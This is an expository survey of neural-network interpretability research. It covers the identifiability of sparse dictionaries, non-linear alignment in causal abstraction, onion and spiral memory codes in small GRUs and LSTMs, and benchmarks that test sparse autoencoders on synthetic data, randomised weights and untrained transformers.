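If exactly one of the three features at 120 degrees in the plane is active at a time, every activation lies on one of three rays from the origin. A few recordings from each ray are enough to find all three directions, and any other three-atom dictionary that rebuilds each activation from a single atom must use the same rays. Stretching the coordinates moves the rays and the atoms together, so the dictionary is still identifiable in the new coordinates, even if a different one now scores better on an autoencoder's objective.

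If two features are active at a time, with strengths that vary freely, the activations fill the plane. If all three directions are rotated by 30 degrees, every activation is still a non-negative combination of two of the new directions. The same is true for any three directions that do not all fit in one half of the plane. Identifying the true directions would then require an assumption beyond sparsity, for example about how the strengths vary.

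Extra dimensions can restore identifiability. Suppose the space has at least four dimensions, any four atoms are linearly independent, and each activation mixes two atoms. Activations that mix the same pair of atoms lie in a plane. Two of these planes meet in the line along an atom if their pairs share that atom, and only at the origin if they share none. Given enough recordings from every pair to identify its plane, the lines where the planes meet give the directions of the atoms.

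With $k$ active atoms, the corresponding condition is that any $2k$ atoms are linearly independent. This ensures that no activation has two different descriptions with $k$ atoms or fewer. The argument also assumes that there is no noise, the researcher uses the right number of atoms, and every combination of $k$ atoms occurs often enough. It requires no information about the network beyond the vectors, which is why identifiability is attractive at level 1.

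Real activations are unlikely to satisfy these conditions. A dictionary of 16,000 atoms has about 128 million pairs, which a large dataset might conceivably cover. But with 64 atoms active at once, a typical setting for a TopK autoencoder, there are roughly $10^{180}$ combinations, more than any dataset could cover. The argument shows only that these conditions are sufficient, so weaker ones may also be enough.

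The assumption that activations are sparse sums of atoms may also fail. Shi and colleagues point out that sparse dictionaries target features that are linear, one-dimensional, confined to one layer and sparse enough for the method. An angle stored as a position on a circle takes two coordinates, so no single atom can represent it. A dictionary can still approximate the circle with many atoms, each covering a short arc, but the number of atoms depends on the dictionary's size, not on the network.

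Recurrent networks may not keep to one direction per feature, for a reason that does not apply to feedforward layers. In a linear recurrent network, each step multiplies the old state by the same matrix, so the direction of a stored feature changes as it ages. If the matrix is a quarter turn, a feature that enters along $(1, 0)$ lies along $(0, 1)$ after one step and along $(-1, 0)$ after two. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 study in which Sharma and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat their inputs after a delay. To keep $d$ features available through a delay of $\tau$ steps, the state must account for $d(\tau+1)$ combinations of feature and age, or 20 for five features and a delay of three. The two-dimensional networks that Sharma and colleagues analysed most closely retained five features with no delay, three with a delay of one, two with a delay of two, and one with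 any longer delay. Only about 8% to 54% of the trained networks had these geometries, so other solutions exist. But a researcher who assumed one atom per feature in such a network would count a single feature at different ages as several features.

Identifiability also concerns what the data determine, and training can reach a different solution. Shi and colleagues cite 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues on autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score on such evaluations is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own directions.

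### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that interventions, which test what a network uses, do not avoid these ambiguities by themselves.

Their subject is causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The algorithm is a graph of variables that leads from the input to the answer; one variable might be "the first two inputs are equal". An invertible alignment map $\phi$ converts a hidden state into new coordinates, and the researcher assigns a block of these coordinates to each variable. To test a variable, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and replaces the variable's block in the first run with its block from the second. The inverse map $\phi^{-1}$ turns the result back into a hidden state, and the network continues from there. The researcher makes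 the same swap in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and colleagues, trains $\phi$ by gradient descent to make the outputs match. Both the tests and the training require level 4.

The usual choice of $\phi$ is a linear map that preserves lengths and angles. Sutter and colleagues prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

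- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite strings of text.
- Every layer is injective, so hidden states lose nothing about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one hidden state that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm its own set.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption, that each hidden state identifies its input, also underlies the argument about mutual information. Here it lets the alignment map $\phi$ act as a lookup table that recovers the input and writes the algorithm's variables into the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map needs only to return a hidden state that leads to the required output, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The researcher may therefore credit the network with a computation done entirely by the alignment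 map.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training would find such a map, which the existence proof does not show. In their first task, a small MLP receives four vectors and must decide whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" matches the answer to "are the last two equal?". With linear maps, alignment with an algorithm that computes both equalities became much worse in the third layer, which suggests that the earlier layers hold these variables. With a reversible neural network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect in all layers, so it no longer indicated where the variables were held. The most complex map achieved over 80% accuracy even on a randomly initialised MLP. However, for an algorithm that copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspected that the map was too small,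 because in further experiments the hidden states did seem to encode the vector.

Their second task uses language models from the Pythia family. A sentence introduces two people, one of them then gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size, down to 31 million parameters. Untrained models violate the theorem's fifth assumption, so these results extend to cases the theorem does not cover.

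The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map aligned the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect alignment later in training. Linear maps came close only on the fully trained model, and their alignment improved roughly as the model's performance did. This pattern suggests that linear maps are better for detecting what a network has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify this intuition formally. They also note that the linear map is sometimes more accurate than the model, so even a linear map may be learning part of the task itself.

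Linear readouts can find unlearned functions in other settings too. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Hänni and colleagues about suitable random one-layer networks with many yes-or-no inputs. A linear map built from the signs of the weights can read whether both inputs are on for every pair of inputs. The error shrinks as the layer widens. The networks are untrained, and later computation doesn't have to use any of these values.

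Sutter and colleagues stress that the theorem guarantees a map only for known inputs and a known network, which they liken to extreme overfitting. It does not guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. In their main experiments, the learned maps worked on unseen test examples, but accuracy was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from training. A test set with new names can therefore expose a map that has memorised the training names, which an ordinary held-out set may miss.

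## A recurrent network whose memory defeats ordinary probes

A network can store nearly everything about its input in one activation, yet a linear probe may recover almost none of it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found this in small GRUs that had learned to memorise and repeat a sequence. They call this an onion representation, because a readout has to peel the tokens off the activation one at a time.

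### The repeat task

Each sequence has up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, and a token can occur more than once. The GRU reads the tokens one by one, then a marker that starts the repeat phase, and must output the same tokens in the same order. While repeating, it receives each token it outputs as its next input (called feedback below). A single vector, the network's state at the end of the input phase, must hold all the information it keeps about the sequence.

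Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs of six widths, from 48 to 1,024 coordinates, on a million sequences, with five runs per width. On 5,000 new sequences, the width-48 networks repeated 95% without error, the width-64 networks repeated 97%, and the wider ones repeated nearly all.

The obvious way to store a sequence is to give each position its own set of directions, one for each token. With 30 tokens and nine positions, that makes 270 directions, which have to overlap heavily in a 64-dimensional space. A network could instead use the same 30 directions for every position and mark a token's position by the size of the vector along its direction.

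The update rule of a GRU allows both. At each step the new state is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is a candidate computed from the current token and the old state, $z_t$ holds one gate value for each coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. In a network of width 1,024, the gates of different coordinates shut sharply at different times, so each group of coordinates kept a different part of the sequence. In a network of width 64, all the gates closed gradually and together. Suppose they take the values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05 over three tokens, and that the candidate depends only on the current token. The final state then contains the three tokens at strengths 0.456, 0.19 and 0.05, each fainter than the one before.

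### Three tokens on a line

Csordás and colleagues also built a toy model with a fixed schedule, in which each token enters at 0.4 times the strength of the previous one. Let there be two tokens, $a$ and $b$, with perpendicular directions of length 1, and sequences of three tokens. The scales are 1, 0.4 and 0.16, so the sequence a, b, a becomes

$$a + 0.4\,b + 0.16\,a = 1.16\,a + 0.4\,b.$$

The first token decoded is the one with the largest coefficient, $a$. Subtracting it at scale 1 leaves $0.16a + 0.4b$. The largest coefficient now belongs to $b$, and subtracting $b$ at scale 0.4 leaves $0.16a$, so the third token is $a$. This works because each scale is larger than the sum of all later ones, which is true for any ratio below 0.5. The trained GRU can do the subtraction because its last output is fed back into it and identifies the token to remove.

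A linear probe has no such procedure. The coefficients of $a$ and $b$ always add up to 1.56, so the eight possible sequences all lie on one straight line, and the coefficient of $a$ identifies the sequence.

| Sequence | bbb | bba | bab | baa | abb | aba | aab | aaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of a | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| Third token | b | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |

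On a line, a linear probe for a yes-or-no property is a single threshold. For the first token, a threshold of 0.8 classifies all eight sequences correctly. The best threshold for the second token classifies six correctly. The third token's value alternates along the line, so no threshold classifies more than five correctly. An affine change of coordinates doesn't help, because it turns the line into another line with the sequences in the same or the reverse order.

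A linear readout can still recover the total strength of $a$, such as 1.16, exactly. The difficulty lies in splitting that total into 1 and 0.16, much as one reads the digits of a number. An MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units can do it, but its output has to change sign seven times along the line, which takes at least six hidden units. For the last of nine tokens the sign has to change 511 times, which takes at least 510. Peeling needs only nine rounds of the same two operations. (With 30 tokens the states no longer lie on a line, so these counts apply only to the toy.)

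*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more general class of codes, tensor product representations, in which the same obstacle can appear. The network multiplies every coordinate of each item's vector by every coordinate of a vector for the item's role, here its position, and then adds up the results for all the items. If the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear map can recover each item from the sum. In the onion code the position vectors are the single numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16, which are multiples of one another, so no linear map can separate the positions.

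### Editing the memory

Csordás and colleagues used interventions to find out which code the trained GRUs use. They edited the final state so that it should represent a different sequence, had the unchanged GRU decode it, and counted how often the GRU produced the expected sequence.

They tested three hypotheses. The first is that each position has its own linear subspace. To test it, they used a variant of distributed alignment search that also learns which coordinates belong to which position, then replaced a position's coordinates with those from another sequence's state. The second hypothesis is that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring tokens. This would suit a network that receives its own output as input, because it could use the token it has just output to find the next one, although it would need something more when a token occurs twice.

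The third hypothesis is the onion code. To replace the token at position $j$, the edit adds a scaled difference of two learned token vectors:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + c.$$

The vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $c$ are also learned, and $\gamma$ sets how fast the scale of each coordinate decays. In the toy example, changing the second token of a, b, a from $b$ to $a$ means adding $0.4(a - b)$ to the code, which gives $1.56a$, the code for a, a, a.

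| Share of edits that gave the expected sequence | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

At widths 48 and 64, only the onion edits work. As a control, fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the exponential decay, lowered the accuracy to 0.21.

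The subspace edits might have failed at small widths because the search for subspaces was too weak. To check this, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs without feedback, which receive only a blank token at each step of the repeat phase. In these networks the edits for pairs of neighbours reached 0.95 at width 64, so the search can succeed in a space that small.

The onion edits also work in the widest networks, where each position has its own subspace, so their high accuracy is not enough to identify an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suspect that they work there because every coordinate has its own decay rate in the formula, which lets the edits roughly imitate gates that close at different times. The case for an onion code at widths 48 and 64 therefore also depends on the failure of both kinds of subspace edit. Width 128 falls in between. The paper's introduction lists it among the networks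 with linear codes, but even the edits for pairs succeed only about half the time there.

### Reading the memory

Csordás and colleagues then trained five kinds of probe to recover the sequence from the final state. The linear and MLP probes predict all the positions at once. One GRU probe works like the original decoder and receives its own outputs as inputs, while a second receives no inputs.

The fifth probe, the peeling probe, follows the toy model's decoding procedure. A small MLP classifies the current vector as one of the 30 tokens. The probe then subtracts that token's learned vector, scaled by the learned factor for that position, and classifies what is left.

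| Probe | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 1,024 | Width 64, trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| MLP | 0.04 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GRU with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peeling | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The first three columns are for networks trained with feedback. At width 64 the peeling probe recovers 97% of the sequences, so the final state contains them, but the linear and MLP probes recover almost none.

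These scores appear to count whole sequences, since 0.01 is lower than the one in 30 expected from guessing single tokens. This is a strict measure, because a probe that got each of seven tokens right 60% of the time, independently, would recover only about 3% of the sequences. In the toy code, a linear probe can read the first token perfectly, and the same may be partly true of the trained networks. A score of 0.01 therefore rules out a linear readout of the whole sequence, but some of its tokens may still be linearly readable.

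The probes that Csordás and colleagues tried did not learn to read an onion representation, but this does not establish their conclusion that no decoder without feedback can read one. Writing out the peeling probe's nine rounds in sequence gives a counterexample, an ordinary feedforward network that is deeper than their MLP probe, takes only the final state as input, and does all the subtracting internally. The MLP probe's low score suggests that such a solution is at least hard for gradient descent to find without the right structure built in.

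### Knowing the code and knowing the architecture

The peeling probe has no gates, unlike the network's GRU cell. It is based on the hypothesis that the code uses the same token vectors repeatedly at decreasing scales. The GRU probe without feedback copies the cell's architecture but recovers only a quarter of the sequences at width 64. Knowing the encoding scheme helped more in reading this memory than knowing the cell's architecture.

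Fitting any of these probes takes level 2 knowledge, because the vectors must all come from the end of the input phase. Finding the scheme took more knowledge, since Csordás and colleagues thought of it after looking at the gates, which they could recognise only because they knew they had a GRU. Someone without that knowledge could still try a peeling probe on unexplained vectors, but its success would not reveal the code, because it also scores 0.96 on the networks of width 64 trained without feedback, which a linear probe reads nearly as well.

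Those networks also show that the type of cell does not fix the encoding. They have the same cell, width and task as the networks with onion codes, yet the linear probe scores 0.89 on them and 0.01 on the onion-code networks. The two groups differ in feedback, which is a connection and so arguably part of the architecture, but feedback is absent during the input phase, when the network writes its memory. A researcher who examined only that phase would see two identical layouts with different codes. Feedback alone does not determine the code either, since at width 1,024 the networks with feedback are linearly readable too. Feedback makes an onion code usable, and a narrow state makes training more likely to produce one.

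### Magnitude codes beyond the GRU

Csordás and colleagues caution that they studied one task and one type of cell, and that only the small networks depended on the onion code. The code also suits only memories that a network recalls in order or in reverse, because to reach a token in the middle, the network must first peel off everything stored above it.

Numerical precision sets another limit. In the toy model, the ninth token would have a scale of about 0.0007. Adding that to 1 changes nothing in the 16-bit format bf16, where the next number after 1 is about 1.008. GRUs still learned onion codes in bf16, perhaps because many coordinates hold redundant copies.

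Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs, state-space models and transformers could develop similar codes, because a large language model has to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream. They did not test this, and attention makes it less necessary for a transformer to pack a whole sequence into one vector.

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on an LSTM, a recurrent network whose memory consists of two vectors. The network had a width of 128 and had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, phoneme by phoneme. They measured each phoneme's contribution by subtracting the state before it from the state after it. The contributions became smaller later in the word, as the onion code predicts, but they also changed direction. The same phoneme's contributions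 had similar directions at neighbouring positions and nearly perpendicular ones at distant positions.

Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral code, in which the scale shrinks and the direction turns by a fixed angle at each step. They tested it by replacing one phoneme and checking the whole output, as in the edits on the GRUs.

| Edit to the LSTM's state | Result should be a made-up word | Result should be a real word |
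|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| One subspace per two positions | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

The spiral's advantage is mostly at later positions, where the decaying scales are close together. The spiral formula has fewer parameters than the onion formula, so extra parameters don't explain the advantage. The rotation raises accuracy, from 0.64 to 0.72, only when the scale steadily decays. When Momeni and colleagues added the rotation to the original onion formula, which also has a linear term, accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.62.

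They studied a single trained network, and they propose testing next whether the angle per position grows towards a right angle in larger networks. If it does, the spiral would connect the two codes found in GRUs. A spiral with no turning is an onion, while enough turning, in enough dimensions, gives each position its own directions, which a linear probe can read.

The same study looked for the code in the human auditory cortex, whose layout nobody knows in detail. It used recordings from 59 electrodes placed over this area in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to short sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next became smaller as a word went on, with a rank correlation of −0.38 between the size of the change and the phoneme's position. The decline mostly remained among phonemes that were about equally predictable. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that this shows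 a magnitude code for position is available in the recordings, but doesn't show that the brain reads it. The recordings also had too few repetitions of each phoneme to test for rotation.

### Non-linear codes in language models

Research on larger models has found other codes that depart from one direction per feature. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions, and its strong version is that they represent all the features they use this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for and against it. The survey lists the onion code only for GRUs, and lists circular and spiral codes for transformers as large as Llama 3 70B.

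A linear probe can usually read these codes more easily than the onion code. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use such circles to calculate with days and months. No single direction puts the days in order, but a straight line can separate any one of the seven points on the circle from the other six, so a linear probe can still identify the day. In the toy onion code, by contrast, the sequences that share a third token are scattered along a line among the others. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace.

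*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) also reports curves in newer models. It examines quantities such as indentation and bracket depth in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. A quantity's values lay along a one-dimensional curve if the model could compute it from the current token alone, but their arrangement had more dimensions or no clear order if the model had to combine information from several positions. The curve for indentation was much more strongly twisted in Qwen3-4B than in the Gemma models, so the geometry differs even among transformers.

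A linear probe can fail even when the network's code is linear, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong property. The survey describes a 2023 experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62% to 75% accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

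Onion codes cause the same problem for sparse autoencoders as for linear probes. A dictionary with atoms along $a$ and $b$ would describe the sequence a, b, a as 1.16 and 0.4, which gives the right directions but combines the two positions of a into one coefficient. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) cites onion codes among its reasons for a sparse autoencoder whose encoder picks the atom that best matches the activation, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on what remains. On four vision and vision-language models, this autoencoder explained more of the variance than standard ones with the same number of active atoms, which the paper treats as indirect evidence that it finds features a linear encoder misses.

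The paper did not test the method on onion codes, and the toy example suggests that it would fall short there. The encoder removes as much of the chosen atom as the activation contains, so its first step would subtract all of $1.16a$ and remove the third token along with the first. The peeling probe avoids this because it has learned from labelled sequences that the first token has a scale of exactly 1.

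## Sparse dictionaries tested where the right answer is known

Csordás and colleagues could score their probes because they knew which tokens each GRU had received. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that a sparse autoencoder should find in a language model. Researchers therefore judge a dictionary by indirect signs, such as how accurately it reconstructs the activations or how easily people can describe its atoms. To check how reliable those signs are, several groups have used cases where the right answer is known, either untrained transformers, which have no learned features, or artificial activations built from a list of features.

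### Artificial activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations without a network. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. This favoured the autoencoders, because the data were exactly the sparse sums that the method assumes. Each autoencoder also had 3,200 atoms, one for every true feature, and aimed for 20 active atoms at a time.

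The tests covered four designs, including TopK and JumpReLU. BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a batch of activations, so some activations use more atoms than others. A Matryoshka autoencoder has nested dictionaries that must each rebuild the activation on their own, which pushes common features into the smallest dictionary.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions, so the other designs failed because of how they search.

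In a second version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to how many features an autoencoder has recovered here. The rarer half of the features accounts for less than 1% of all appearances, so an autoencoder could miss every one of them with almost no increase in that error.

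*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features form trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when its parent, "dog", is active and no other breed is. A few features are very common, most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About 34 are active at a time. The dictionaries have only 4,096 atoms because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a real language model to have more features than any dictionary has atoms.

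They matched each atom to the true feature closest to it in direction, then measured how well the atom's activity predicted that feature's presence. The F1 score is high only if the atom is rarely active without the feature and rarely inactive when the feature is present. The best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. These features were therefore almost perfectly decodable, and the shortfall came from the autoencoders.

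Matching pursuit, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses to select one atom at a time, gave the best reconstructions but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose but its recovery got worse. They conclude that it uses chance overlaps between directions to fit the activations more closely. This weakens the earlier argument that its better reconstructions on vision models are a sign of features other autoencoders miss.

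When a dictionary has too few atoms, training favors blending several features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this part of the problem a good design should solve, because it also affects dictionaries for language models. Adding atoms may not be enough, since three of the four designs failed in the smaller test even though they had an atom for every feature.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark, with different results. The last column below shows recovery, which they measured as the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest atom.

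| Design, with 100 active atoms | Variance explained | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.840 | 0.375 |

In this comparison, the designs that reconstructed better also recovered more of the true features, apart from a near tie in the middle. Matryoshka came last instead of first. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK. Reconstruction error can evidently rank some sets of autoencoders correctly, but someone who doesn't know the true features cannot tell whether it ranks their set correctly.

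### Checking the other scores

Reconstruction error is not enough to judge a dictionary, so researchers have devised other scores. The standard collection for language models is SAEBench. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested some of its scores on the same artificial data, using 35 autoencoders of five designs. The test also included a perfect dictionary, whose atoms were the 4,096 most common true directions and whose strengths were always correct.

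Sparse probing, which trains a probe to detect a property from the strengths of only a few atoms, performed best. It assumes that a good dictionary concentrates each property in a few atoms. When the probe used one atom to detect one feature, the rank correlation between its score and the match with the true directions was 0.70. But with 16 atoms, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though the average similarity between atoms and their matching true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across autoencoders.

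Another score, spurious correlation removal, starts with a probe trained on examples in which two properties always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It measures how much of the resulting bias disappears when the researcher switches off the atoms linked to the unwanted property. At the usual setting, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 atoms switched off, autoencoders that matched the true directions better tended to score worse, with a correlation of −0.64. The 500-atom score also fell during training for autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

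These tests used level 1 knowledge, since an artificial activation has no layer or component to know about. They cannot check whether people can describe the atoms in words, because the artificial features have no meaning.

### Dictionaries with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose training they restricted. In one version, the atoms were fixed random directions and training changed only the encoder. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, and training changed only the atoms and their activation thresholds. In a third, the atoms could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

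The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probe predicts a property from a single atom, and a score of 0.5 is chance. The editing test might, for example, replace the atom strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model changes its answer about the country but keeps its answers about other facts, such as the language.

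| Version | Variance explained | Single-atom probe | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

For the interpretability score, GPT-4o-mini described an atom from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 100 other texts would activate it. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one whose atoms were kept near their random starting values. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the atoms scored above 0.7.

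Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match trained autoencoders, but their own significance tests suggest that this is too strong. The trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for the probe, and 20 of 30 for editing. The comparisons covered two designs, two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. Each used three runs per version, too few to treat the nonsignificant differences as ties.

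The restricted versions also learned more than the word "random" suggests. With fixed atoms, the encoder still learned when to activate each one, and the probe and the descriptions depend only on that. A minimum similarity of 0.8 leaves considerable freedom too. If $r$ is an atom's random starting direction and $f$ is a feature perpendicular to it, both of length 1, the atom can move to

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

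which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An atom that obeys the limit can therefore still point substantially towards a feature.

The random encoder is the more informative comparison, because training had no effect on which patterns its atoms respond to. It did worse than the trained autoencoder on every measure in the table, but still reached 0.638 on the probe and 0.641 on editing. With tens of thousands of atoms, some will correlate with almost any property by chance. A dictionary's score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a random dictionary of the same size.

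### Untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the autoencoder. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of network with the same architecture but little or no learning. The first was the Pythia model before its first training step. The second had random weights, with each matrix matching the mean and variance of its trained counterpart. The third was the same as the second except that it kept the trained token embeddings.

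They also ran a control in which the score ought to fail, keeping the trained weights but giving every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 atoms sampled from each autoencoder, using examples of each atom. It then judged from each description whether highlighted tokens in new examples activated the atom. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped from layer to layer, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised networks did relatively poorly at the smallest sizes, but the gap was narrower in larger models. In a subset of the experiments, training the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

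A network with random weights can produce describable atoms because its input is already structured. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ holds their strengths. A layer that multiplies by random weights $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z.$$

Because the sparse strengths stay the same when the directions change, an autoencoder may find them again. Random nonlinear layers may even make the data sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a random two-layer MLP, the outputs were easier to rebuild from a few atoms than the inputs had been. They leave open whether preserved or added sparsity explains the results on transformers.

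The atoms of the trained and randomised networks did differ in how widely their activity was spread across different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured. In trained networks the spread grew with depth, as it would if later layers held more abstract features, whereas in randomised networks most atoms responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. An atom that is active only on the word "the" is easy to describe and scores well, but it shows only that the word can be decoded. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders learn something extra from trained networks, but they do not rule it out.

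The finding may not extend beyond language. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike most words, need not be rare, so a random network has less in its input to pass on.

In these experiments, level 1 knowledge is enough for the autoencoder and for the measure of spread, which uses only the atoms' strengths and the tokens. For the untrained comparison, a researcher must also know the architecture, to reproduce it with random weights, and the trained weights, to match their scale.

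### Repeated training runs

Chanin reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders differing only in their random starting point shared about 30% of their atoms. If activations determined a dictionary and training reliably found it, these autoencoders would have ended with the same atoms. Researchers who train a single autoencoder and interpret its atoms one by one would have studied a largely different list if they had used another random seed.

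A low overlap can come from dictionaries that are incomplete in different ways, so this result does not mean that 70% of the atoms are wrong. Suppose a network had 16,384 features and each run perfectly recovered a random 4,096 of them. Two runs would then share only 25% of their atoms on average. Real training favours common features, so correct dictionaries should overlap more than this.

The random seed affects comparisons between designs too. Chanin trained four closely related Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, three times each. On several SAEBench scores, including single-atom probing, a different design scored best with each of the three seeds. Repeating the training guards against this. But even perfect agreement between runs would not prove that the atoms are features the network uses, because the training objective may lead to the same wrong atoms every time.

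### When the activations fit more than one answer

Suppose a layer stores an object's colour and shape in four coordinates, for blue, red, square and circle. A blue square is (1, 0, 1, 0) and a red circle is (0, 1, 0, 1). A dictionary with one atom for each colour and each shape reconstructs any of the four objects from two atoms at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. Another dictionary has one atom for each whole object, such as (0.707, 0, 0.707, 0) for a blue square. It uses one atom at strength 1.414, for a penalty of $1.414\lambda$. Both dictionaries have four atoms and reconstruct every object exactly, so training with the penalty favours the whole-object dictionary. Training a TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ would also favour it, but with $k = 2$ both dictionaries would do equally well.

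Which dictionary matches the network depends on how later components use the activations. Two networks could have identical activations at this layer, but one might sort objects by colour in one later component and by shape in another, while the other might respond only to blue squares. No method based only on those activations can identify which features each network uses.

The preference for whole objects also depends on the size of the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 atoms if the dictionary codes them separately and 100 if it codes every combination. With 20 atoms, coding them separately would work better, but with 100, coding the combinations could again reduce the penalty. A researcher could therefore find different features in the same network by choosing a different number of atoms.

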